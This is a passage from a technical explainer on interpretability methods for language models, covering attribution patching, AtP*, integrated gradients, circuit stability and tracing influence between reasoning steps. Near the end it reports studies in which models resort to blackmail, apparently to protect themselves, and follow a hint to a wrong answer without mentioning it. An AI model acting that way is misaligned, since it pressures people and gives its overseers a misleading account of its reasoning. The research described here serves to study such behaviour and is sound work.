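The number of connections grows with the square of the text's length. On 1,024 tokens, each head has 524,800 connections and the model has about 75.6 million. At 100 runs a second, testing them all with one donor would take nearly nine days. Averaging causal effects over many data points multiplies the number of runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that *k* components on *n* data points take on the order of *nk* runs. Larger models need even more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron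 and position in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a text of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with a gradient. If $a$ is an activation on the original text and $a'$ is its value on the donor, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation moves away from its original value. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the network. Scoring any number of activations therefore takes two forward passes, one on each text, and one backward pass.

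For a single connection, both the key and the value change. Let $g(t)$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output at the destination, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the score when the donor's key replaces the original one. Differentiating the head's output gives

$$\hat{E}(s \to t) = A(t,s)\Big[\,W_O\big(v'(s) - v(s)\big) + \Delta\,\big(W_O\,v(s) - o(t)\big)\Big]\cdot g(t)$$

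The first term in the brackets is the change in what the head copies, and the second is the change in where it reads. For source B, a donor value of −10 gives 0.1 × (−20) = −2, which is exact because that example is linear.

The estimate is linear in the donor's key and value, so averaging it over many donors gives the same result as using the donors' average key and value. Resampling and mean replacement therefore get the same estimate, even when their actual effects differ, as they do when later layers use only B's absolute value.

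Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the approximation to links from one component's output to a later component's input. They called the method edge attribution patching and compared it with ACDC, an automated search that actually patches each link and discards those with little effect. On two of three tasks, the gradient scores identified the links in circuits that researchers had already mapped better than ACDC did.

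The scores did this even though they were inaccurate. The third kind of evidence was a direct comparison with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and there $R^2$ was only 0.27. Syed and colleagues concluded that the gradient overstated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to the donor's and found that the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect. Scores with errors like these can still give a useful ranking, but they can't support a claim about how much a head carries.

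Attribution patching also needs a metric with a nonzero gradient at the starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, is zero when they haven't changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the starting point is therefore zero for every link, so attribution patching estimates every effect as zero.

### Saturated attention

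The softmax causes the most serious errors for attention heads. Suppose a head chooses between two sources, and the first one's score is 6 higher than the second's. Its weight is

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6}} \approx 0.9975$$

The donor's key changes the gap by −12, from 6 to −6. The slope of the weight at the starting point is $A(1-A) \approx 0.0025$, so the gradient estimate of the change in weight is −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03. The true change is about −0.995, from 0.9975 to 0.0025, because the head has switched almost entirely to the other source. The estimate is 34 times too small.

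The same thing happens in reverse when a source with almost no weight would receive a large weight on the donor text. The gradient can also overestimate a change. When the scores are equal, the slope is 0.25, so a score change of −12 gives a predicted weight change of −3, although the weight can't fall by more than 0.5.

Saturation matters because heads that have located their target token are often saturated. Gradients would make a Name Mover Head that attends almost entirely to " Mary" seem hardly to depend on the queries that produced that attention.

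### AtP\*, step by step

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to find the components that attribution patching misses. They care less about false positives, since these can be identified by actually patching the flagged components.

**Recomputing the softmax.** The first correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them:

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{j} \big(A'(t,j) - A(t,j)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A(t,j)}$$

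For a query, the donor's query and the original keys give the new weights directly. Keys look more expensive, because each one needs its own softmax at every later destination. But when only one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions. The new weight on that source is

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{\Delta}}$$

and every other weight gets multiplied by $(1-A')/(1-A)$. In the example above, this gives the correct change of −0.995. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

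Kramár and colleagues add up a key's effects over all later destinations, because ordinary patching changes the key for all of them. Keeping the terms separate gives an estimate for each connection. The same shortcut also works when the key and value change together, as in the causal definition:

$$\hat{E}(s \to t) = \left[\frac{1-A'}{1-A}\big(o(t) - c(t,s)\big) + A'\,W_O\,v'(s) - o(t)\right]\cdot g(t)$$

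The brackets hold the exact change in the head's output, so only the layers after the head are approximate.

**Dropping gradients layer by layer.** Gradient estimates can also miss a component when its direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, as happens when later heads counteract it. Suppose a head in the ninth layer of a 12-layer model has a direct effect of 1.0 and an effect of −0.8 through the eleventh layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the effect through the eleventh layer by a quarter, that effect becomes −1.0 and the head's score is 0.

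The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. Blocking the eleventh layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0. Blocking the head's own layer always gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the score at 0. AtP\* adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, giving 1.0 / 11, or 0.09. That is still less than half the true effect, but the head now ranks above components that have no effect.

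GradDrop's three most striking rescues in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model were neurons. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which clearly indicates cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

**Verifying the top candidates.** The experimenter then patches the components in order of their estimated scores, replacing the estimates with measured effects. This takes one run for each candidate on each text pair.

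Finally, the experimenter bounds the effects of the unverified components by patching random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. The experimenter estimates each unverified component's effect by subtracting the average effect of subsets without it from the average effect of subsets with it. This method resembles subset regression, and interactions between components bias the estimate by an amount proportional to the inclusion probability. The experimenter then uses a statistical test to find the smallest effect size that they can rule out for every unverified component.

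For example, suppose subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the largest estimated difference is 0.05. If each of 1,000 subsets has a 3% chance of including a component, about 30 will include it, and the experimenter can rule out an effect above 0.28 with 99% confidence. With 10,000 subsets, the limit falls to 0.12. The limit applies to the average signed effect, so it doesn't rule out large effects that cancel between texts. It also relies on the subsets' effects being roughly normally distributed.

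| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per text pair |
| Recomputing the softmax | Less than 2 more forward passes per pair |
| GradDrop | 1 backward pass per layer for each pair, or about half that with reuse |
| Verification | 1 forward pass per candidate and pair |
| Random subsets | 1 forward pass per subset |

### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each head's query, key, value and output at every position and, separately, each neuron. The texts included a Mary and John sentence, a prompt asking for Barcelona's country with Beijing as the donor, and a pair of unrelated passages. They also used the 120 Mary and John pairs and a set of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

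Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of runs needed to find and verify the components with the largest real effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that used only real patching, including random subsets and searches that patch components in blocks and then look inside the important blocks. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages. Recomputing the softmax gave most of the further improvement for attention heads. GradDrop helped on single pairs but less on the larger sets, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't recur on the next. For heads on many texts, they therefore recommend the softmax correction without GradDrop.

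They judged the estimates by rank and did not test whether their sizes were accurate. AtP\* also did notably worse on the Mary and John pairs when they restored original activations in a donor run instead of corrupting the original run, and they could not explain why. The results support using AtP\* to choose what to patch, then measuring the effects with real patching.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with newer models. It looked for heads that improve the translation of ambiguous words when forced to put 99% of their attention on a helpful word, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. The study used gradients on the attention weights to pick candidate heads, then tested them with real interventions, which saved over 96% of the computation.

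The ranking depended heavily on the choice of metric. Average precision, which is 1 when all the useful candidates rank first, was 0.45 to 0.68 across seven tests when the gradient came from a comparison between right and wrong words, but below 0.04 in six of the seven when it came from the probability of the right word alone. More attention may often raise the probabilities of right and wrong words together, which doesn't help the model choose.

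### Averaging the gradient along a path

Another remedy for saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the two texts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced this variant of edge attribution patching in 2024 as EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It moves the input embeddings in a straight line from the donor to the original and averages the gradients along the way. In the attention example, if the score gap itself moves evenly from 6 to −6, averaging five gradients gives a predicted change of −0.98, close to the true −0.995. EAP-IG requires one backward pass per step instead of a single pass.

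The path also solves the problem with KL divergence, because the predictions at intermediate points differ from the original ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that KL divergence counts any movement of probability as a change, so it can't distinguish a link that helps the right answer from one that hurts it.

Integrated gradients measure something slightly different from patching one connection, because the gradients are taken at points along the path where every other activation in the network has changed too. The intermediate embeddings, such as one halfway between two names, also don't correspond to any real word.

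Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a further problem. An activation seldom moves evenly when the input does, but EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. Let $a^k$ be the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient there. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

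Conductance, which their method CEAP uses, multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation really moves during that step.

An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. A network adds the outputs of two branches, and its input $x$ moves from 0 to 1. In the first branch, the activation is $x$ and the output is the square of the activation. In the second, the activation is $x^2$ and the output is 1.2 times the square of the activation.

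| | Real change in output | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second branch | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Integrated gradients ranked the branches in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks them correctly when the branches add. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact. For those, even real patching doesn't give a unique way to divide the credit.

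### How much the scores vary between samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary from one text pair to the next. When they actually patched every link in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, a link's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching to estimate the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

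If a link's standard deviation is half its mean, 25 pairs bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it takes 100 pairs. A large enough sample therefore gives a reliable average even when the effect varies between texts. But more texts don't reduce the gradient's approximation error, so the gradient estimate can converge to the wrong value.

Circuits are less stable than averages, because a small change in score can push a link above or below the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling each original dataset with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each one. Across GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index between two circuits (the number of links in both divided by the number in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their links.

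Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the Mary and John task, one variant's circuit had nine links, the median circuit across seven variants had six, and the two shared only one. With so few links, a handful of borderline cases can change most of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamples.

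Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance would reduce the instability. For each of three tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 texts and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The circuits from different samples overlapped more than with EAP-IG or about as much, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Better weighting of the gradients therefore removes some of the instability.

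Some differences between prompts reflect real differences in how the model processes them. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each sentence in a subject–verb agreement task. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing prompts, but they compared circuits for whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual sentences. A score averaged over both groups may describe neither, and its standard error does not show this.

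### The spectral alternative

Zhang and colleagues propose Spectral Circuit Analysis, which needs no donors. They take gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. For each of 100 examples of a task, they write five paraphrases and average the gradients, so that the effects of wording tend to cancel. Within each layer, they use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A head scores highly if its weights have a large share in those directions and the layer's gradients point in a consistent direction across examples.

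They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on 12 tasks, then patched them in that order to see how quickly the answer changed. On nine tasks, the ranking was about as good as those from edge attribution patching and its variants, or better. On the other three, it needed 20 to 40 heads to achieve the same effect as the integrated-gradient variants did with 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the other methods on six of the 12 tasks.

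On the Mary and John task, all of its top ten heads were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, as were EAP-IG's. Its average precision over the full ranking was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the methods with donors and about 0.18 for chance. It ranked the Name Mover Heads higher than EAP-IG did, but missed many of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads, which act earlier in the circuit.

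The spectral score reflects how the loss would respond to changes in a head's weights, while resampling measures how much information the head carries between tokens. A head that writes the same constant on every text can still have a large gradient. The score covers only the matrices that determine what a head copies, not its queries and keys. It also gives each head a single number, with no source or destination. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the score to choose targets for patching, which would measure what each connection carries.

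## From single tokens to spans of text

To average a connection's effect over many texts, an experimenter has to decide which connections in different texts count as the same. This is easy with the Mary and John template, because the connection from position 2 to position 14 always runs from the first name to the last word. Adding one word breaks the match. In "When Mary and John went to the grocery store, John gave a book to", position 14 holds " book" and the final " to" is at position 15. Ordinary texts differ much more, so averaging by position number would mix connections that do unrelated things.

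A common solution is to ignore positions. Syed and colleagues, for example, used edge attribution patching to give each link between two components a single score for all positions.

### What a pooled score hides

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that this pooling causes. An invented example with three links shows both:

| Link's effects | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
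|---|---|---|---|
| +3 at one position, −3 at another | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| +2 at one position | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.3 at each of ten positions | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The link with effects of +3 and −3 has the largest effects, but cancellation makes their sum zero, so it ranks last. The link with ten effects of 0.3 ranks above the one with a single effect of 2. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation.

Connections within one text can easily have effects of opposite sign. If a Name Mover Head mostly copies " Mary" but also copies " John" a little, it raises the logit difference through its connection to " Mary" and lowers it through its connection to " John".

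To measure the two errors, Haklay and colleagues ranked the links in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task by their gradient scores under different pooling rules. For cancellation, they compared summing absolute scores with summing signed scores over the positions in each text, and the two lists of the top 1% of links differed by 17.1%. For overestimation, they compared summing absolute scores with taking only the largest absolute score in each text, and the lists differed by 17.5%. As a control, they applied one rule to different subsets of the texts. Those lists differed by only 3.9% and 3.6%, so most of the disagreement came from the pooling rule rather than the choice of texts.

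These figures don't show which ranking is right. If ten effects of 0.3 add up, the link changes the metric by 3, and the sum correctly measures its total effect. The sum is misleading when the experimenter wants to know where information moves. It is also misleading when they want a small circuit, because keeping a pooled link means keeping it at every position.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for different groups of inputs containing repeated text. To check what pooling had hidden, it then recomputed the gradient scores separately for each position in five models. Between 64% and 74% of the total score was at the position where the model makes its prediction, so pooling may do less damage on that task than on one that depends on several positions. The paper also notes that signed scores can cancel across positions, so it could not divide the differences between groups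 into a part due to links and a part due to positions.

### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues' alternative is position-aware edge attribution patching, or PEAP, which scores every link separately at each position. For links between components at the same position, it uses the ordinary gradient estimate. For a head's connection from source $s$ to destination $t$, it makes three separate replacements:

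| Replacement | Score of the source (before scaling) | Value the head copies |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the source | $q(t)\cdot k(s)$ | $v'(s)$ |
| Key at the source | $q(t)\cdot k'(s)$ | $v(s)$ |
| Query at the destination | $q'(t)\cdot k(s)$ | $v(s)$ |

Primes mark donor activations, and all the other sources keep their original scores and values. After each replacement, the method recomputes the softmax and the head's output $o^*(t)$, then estimates the effect as

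$$\hat{E} = \big(o^*(t) - o(t)\big)\cdot g(t)$$

where $g(t)$ is again the gradient at the head's output. As in AtP\*, only the effect of later layers is approximate.

A head normally uses one query for all its sources. PEAP applies the donor's query to one source at a time to isolate the effect of a single connection. These separate effects may not add up to the effect of replacing the query for all sources at once. For example, if the donor's query raised every score by the same amount, replacing it for all sources would leave the attention weights unchanged, but replacing it for one source at a time would raise that source's weight each time.

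Scoring tokens separately makes the graph large. On the Mary and John task, the graph has about 590,000 links in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B, including links between components at the same position.

Haklay and colleagues first tested PEAP on the greater-than task, in which every prompt has the same 12-token structure. Circuits that distinguished positions reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that pooled positions and had orders of magnitude more links. Part of this difference in size comes from the counting method, since a pooled circuit that needs a link at one position must include it at all 12.

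### Matching spans across texts

For texts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled spans. They call the list of labels a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "war" might have the label "subject", and "Black Plague" would have the same label in another text. The score of a connection between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token connections between them, averaged over the texts:

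$$\hat{E}(S \to T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\;\sum_{s \in S(u)}\;\sum_{t \in T(u)} \hat{E}(s \to t;\,u)$$

Here $S(u)$ and $T(u)$ are the positions of the two spans in text $u$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Signed scores can still cancel within a span or between texts. Longer spans also contribute more terms. A three-token span has 12 connections to a later four-token span, while a pair of single tokens has one.

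The spans must appear in the same order in every text. On the Mary and John task, Haklay and colleagues therefore had to analyse sentences where the right name comes first separately from sentences where it comes second. Putting both names in one span would have avoided this, but would have mixed the signals from " Mary" and " John".

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote schemas and applied them. It did better when told which tokens the target model's output was most sensitive to. On the greater-than task, this information led it to separate the last two digits of the starting year, which the target model has to compare, instead of putting all four digits in one span. Circuits based on the improved schemas matched the target model's predictions about as often as those based on human-written schemas, and sometimes more often.

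### Replacing a whole span at once

The effect of a whole span can differ from the sum of its token scores. When tokens in a span duplicate one another, as backup heads do, each token scores zero even if the model fails without the span.

An experiment on code suggests that such redundancy is common. The two researchers who compared knockout with resampling also gave Pythia-2.8B a Python program more than 500 tokens long. The program ended with a call to the function `calculate_circumference`, and the model had to supply the argument. The right answer was `bar`, because the function required an object of class `B` and only `bar` belonged to that class. The variable and class names were uninformative, so the model had to combine the function's definition with the line that created `bar`.

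The researchers zeroed the attention weights between each pair of tokens, in all heads at once, and drew a graph of the effects. Connections clustered around the two relevant definitions, but most of the individual effects were only just above 0.1. The connection from the variable's name to the end of the program was by far the strongest. Many of the weak connections would not have appeared in a list of the ten strongest.

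When they zeroed the weights between whole lines instead, the ten strongest connections clearly showed information moving from the relevant definitions to the function call. This is probably because few tokens in a definition are essential on their own. A programmer, too, could work out the answer with a bracket or a word missing.

Zeroing whole lines is also a larger intervention than zeroing single tokens, so it could have larger effects just because it disrupts the model more. The line graph had an unexplained connection from the definition of `calculate_area` to that of `calculate_circumference`, and blocking attention within some of the irrelevant functions improved the model's answer. The experiment used only one program and no donor text, so it gives stronger evidence that token scores can miss information spread across tokens than it does about the exact routes that information takes.

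### Routes through a prompt with examples

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, used donor texts to trace routes between whole spans. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list France with Paris and Canada with Ottawa, then end with Japan, and the model should answer "Tokyo". They tested Gemma-2 models on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, giving its past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

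They treated each example's input, output and the separators between them as single positions, however many tokens each contained. The donor prompt kept the separators but replaced every input and output with random words of the same token length. To cut the route from A to B, they replaced the keys and values at A with the donor's, but only for queries at B. They made this replacement, the same one used in the causal definition, in every head and layer at once.

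The simplest hypothesis was that the model handles the examples in parallel. Each output reads its own input, and the final separator, where the model makes its prediction, collects information from all the outputs and from the last input. Bakalova and colleagues kept only these routes and cut the others. They then added "contextualising" routes, through which one example can affect how the model represents a later one. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B with ten examples in the prompt:

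| Task | Full model | Parallel routes only | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country and capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete and sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel routes only) |

For capitalisation, the selected circuit added routes from each output to all later outputs. For capitals, past tenses and sports, it added routes from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. The gains for capitalisation and capitals are far too large to be due to chance. The one-point gain for past tenses is too small to count as evidence, because each test used only 100 prompts.

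Bakalova and colleagues chose the circuits using the 2B model, so the larger models are a useful check. In the 9B model, accuracy on capitalisation was 16% with parallel routes only and 97% with the contextualising routes. In the 27B model, the figures were 34% and 90%. On capitals, the parallel routes alone did much better in these models, at 78% and 80%, and adding the contextualising routes raised both figures to 89%.

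They next varied what the donor had in common with the original to find out what information the routes carried. The model still answered correctly when the routes from the outputs to the final separator carried activations from other correct country–capital pairs, but it failed when the donor paired countries with the wrong capitals, such as Canada with Beijing. These routes therefore carried the relationship between inputs and outputs rather than the particular words. The exception was athletes and sports, where mismatched pairs preserved more than 90% of the accuracy, so the information that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports was nearly enough.

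Bakalova and colleagues used the same approach to test whether the heads' attention to each example depended on its similarity to the last input. They replaced the keys or queries on the routes to the final separator with those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed. The particular words therefore had little influence on where these heads attended.

### What the donor shares with the original

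The keys and queries may still have carried information despite this result. The donor prompts had the same separators in the same places, so the heads could still have found each output by the separator before it. If a connection carries only the presence of a separator, replacing its signal with the donor's changes nothing, just as resampling source A replaced one 5 with another.

The same limitation affects the finding that the separators inside the prompt hardly mattered. Cutting all the routes to and from them lowered the 2B model's accuracy by at most 8 percentage points with ten examples, and the 9B model's by at most 3. Cho and colleagues had earlier found that zeroing connections through such separators harmed performance, and had suggested that they carried information about the inputs. Zeroing also removes the information that a separator is there, while the donor's activations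 preserve it. Both results could therefore be right if these connections mainly carry information about the prompt's layout. (The two studies also used different prompt formats and tasks.)

The model's errors suggest that it was still using the layout. When Bakalova and colleagues cut the routes from the outputs to the final separator, the model often copied the last input or another word from the prompt. The researchers suggest that it could still detect a repeated structure and treated the task as copying. Measuring how much layout information a route carries would require donors with a different layout, which are harder to line up with the original.

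Separators mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. In a harder version of the past-tense task, seven of the ten verbs had the same present and past forms, like "put", so those examples also fitted the copying task. The full model was right 95% of the time, but the parallel routes alone reached 56%. Adding routes between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised this to 68%, and a wider set of routes that included separators reached 90%.

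In that wider circuit, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final separator read from the three unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt containing only unambiguous examples. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements came from unambiguous examples of the right task. The equivalent change to the ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy. The model had apparently adjusted its representation of the unambiguous examples to outweigh the misleading ones, and the replacements lacked this adjustment.

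### Assigning the routes to heads

Cutting a route in every head at once avoids the problem of backup heads, since no head can restore the lost signal along the same route. But the result doesn't reveal which heads carried the signal. Bakalova and colleagues therefore searched for them in a second stage, using prompts with three examples:

1. Estimate from gradients how much the loss would change if each head's output at each position came from the donor.
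2. Replace the lowest-scoring 20% of heads with donor activations, recalculate the scores and repeat until the loss or accuracy gets too much worse.
3. Score the remaining connections within heads by edge attribution patching, and remove the least important ones in the same way.

The contextualising connections were mostly in the lower half of the network, while the connections that gathered information at the final separator were mostly in the middle and upper layers. Many of the connections to the separator belonged to "function vector" heads, which earlier work had identified because their outputs can make a model perform a task even without useful examples.

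Starting from whole routes makes the final graph easier to interpret, because each remaining head belongs to a route the experimenter has already tested. However, the search looks for a small set of heads sufficient for the task, so it can discard a head that carries the same information as one it keeps.

### Information flow between steps of reasoning

Spans become essential for models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At that length, the model's 1,920 heads have about 17 billion connections between tokens, but there are only about 10,000 pairs of sentences.

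"Receiver heads" are attention heads in which a few sentences receive much more attention than the rest from sentences at least four later. To measure the attention between two sentences, a head's attention weights are averaged over all the token pairs between them. Different receiver heads tended to favour the same sentences, especially those that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Sentences containing calculations received little of their attention.

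Averaging over token pairs is another kind of pooling. Suppose every token in a later sentence puts a total attention weight of 0.5 on an earlier sentence. If the earlier sentence has 20 tokens, the average is 0.025, whether the attention is spread evenly or all on one token. If it has five tokens, the average is 0.1, so the shorter sentence scores four times as high for the same total attention.

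Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of them, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads, mostly chosen at random from the same layers, lowered it to 37%. But disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The experiment measures how much the heads matter to the answer, and doesn't show that they carry information from the sentences they attend to.

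One test of links between sentences blocks all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the predictions in each later sentence change. In one problem, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first answered 20, then converted the number to decimal and got 19. Much later, it explained that the first answer had counted a leading zero. Blocking attention to the sentence where the model questioned its first answer strongly affected the predictions in the sentence where it reported 19 and in the one where it explained the discrepancy.

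Bogdan and colleagues intended this method to isolate direct effects between sentences. But blocking a sentence for all later tokens also changes the activations of the sentences in between, which can pass the change on to later sentences. The Gemma-2 experiment avoided this by limiting the change to what a single destination could read.

Later work casts doubt on whether such scores reveal the logic of the reasoning. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled how each step in 1,260 model-written texts related to earlier steps, for example by drawing a conclusion from them or checking them. The causal links between steps, measured with Bogdan and colleagues' method, did not reflect these relations. This mismatch doesn't prove that the measurements are wrong, because a model may use earlier text in ways that its written argument doesn't reflect.

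*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compared correct and incorrect reasoning on the same problems, using scores for how strongly each step depended on earlier ones. In the lower layers, incorrect reasoning depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, while correct reasoning kept a clear link to the question. In the upper layers, the final summary of an incorrect solution had weaker links to the earlier steps. This comparison alone can't show whether the weak links caused the errors or resulted from them.

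### Blocking attention or deleting the text

An experimenter can also delete a reasoning step and run the model on the remaining text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this for each step and measured the change in the log probability of every later step. They averaged over the tokens in the later step because a sum would favour longer steps. But if a deletion changes the log probability of only the number in a 20-token sentence, averaging over the other 19 tokens dilutes the effect.

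They compared several methods by deleting the steps that each ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of later steps fell. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, deletion scored 231, blocking attention in all layers scored 196, and zeroing attention weights in a single layer scored 107. The test favours deletion because it uses the same intervention and measure as the deletion method. The single-layer method was also at a disadvantage because other layers could still attend to the step and a small substitute network replaced all the layers after the intervention. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against attention interventions in general.

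### Resampling sentences instead of activations

Blocking attention and deleting a step both leave the later text as it was. In real use, a model that had written a different step would usually have continued differently too. Bogdan and colleagues measured this by having the model rewrite its reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards, 100 times, and comparing the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only rewrites whose first new sentence had a different meaning:

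$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

In the base-16 problem, the most important sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. Before it, the model was heading for the wrong answer. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence would not have shown its importance, because the calculation that produced the right answer came later.

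Resampling activations and resampling sentences measure different things:

| | Resampling activations | Resampling sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activations from another text | A new sentence that the model writes from the same beginning |
| Later text | Stays the same | The model writes it again |
| What it measures | Effect of a signal inside the network | Effect of a sentence on everything the model writes afterwards |
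| Can it identify a head? | Yes | No |

Sentence resampling needs no matched donor, since each new sentence follows naturally from what comes before it. But it requires many runs. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence solution produces 14,400 texts. The effects of resampling sentences agree only loosely with those of blocking attention, with an average correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

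Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that after a sentence was replaced, models often expressed the same idea again a few sentences later, much as backup heads can restore a lost signal. They therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the text. They tested this in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while sentences that made plans had a larger effect.

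Inserting text that the model would not have written gave misleading results. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons not to go ahead. Sentences that the model had generated in that context sometimes eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences and ones from other contexts had average effects close to zero, because the model often ignored or overrode them. Unnatural sentences can therefore look unimportant because the model can correct them. This is the opposite of the error caused by unnatural activations, which can make a component look too important by damaging the model.

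The closest equivalent to activation patching moves part of a text instead of an activation. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and chose 40 solutions in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each solution into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the solution. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint's influence was spread across many sentences, so testing them one at a time could make each look unimportant, as testing single tokens did in the Python program.

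## Checking whether a head's score can be trusted

Suppose an experimenter resamples a head and the metric falls by 0.4. The head may carry information that the model uses, but faulty code, a lucky choice of texts or general damage to the model could also explain the drop. A small effect is just as ambiguous, because the metric may have had no room to fall. Each of the usual checks rules out one of these explanations:

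| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Confirm exactly which numbers the code changes | The intervention alters other heads |
| Use a task and metric with room to fall | A real effect doesn't register |
| Measure on texts that played no part in choosing the head | The head scored highly by luck |
| Compare with random heads and with heads from the same layer | Any head would have had this effect |
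| Compare with a meaningless change of the same size | Any disturbance at that point would have had this effect |
| Test the head on an unrelated task | The head matters for everything |
| Try the method on a model with a known mechanism | The method picks out the wrong components |
| Test faithfulness and completeness together | The selected heads leave out others that do the same job |

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

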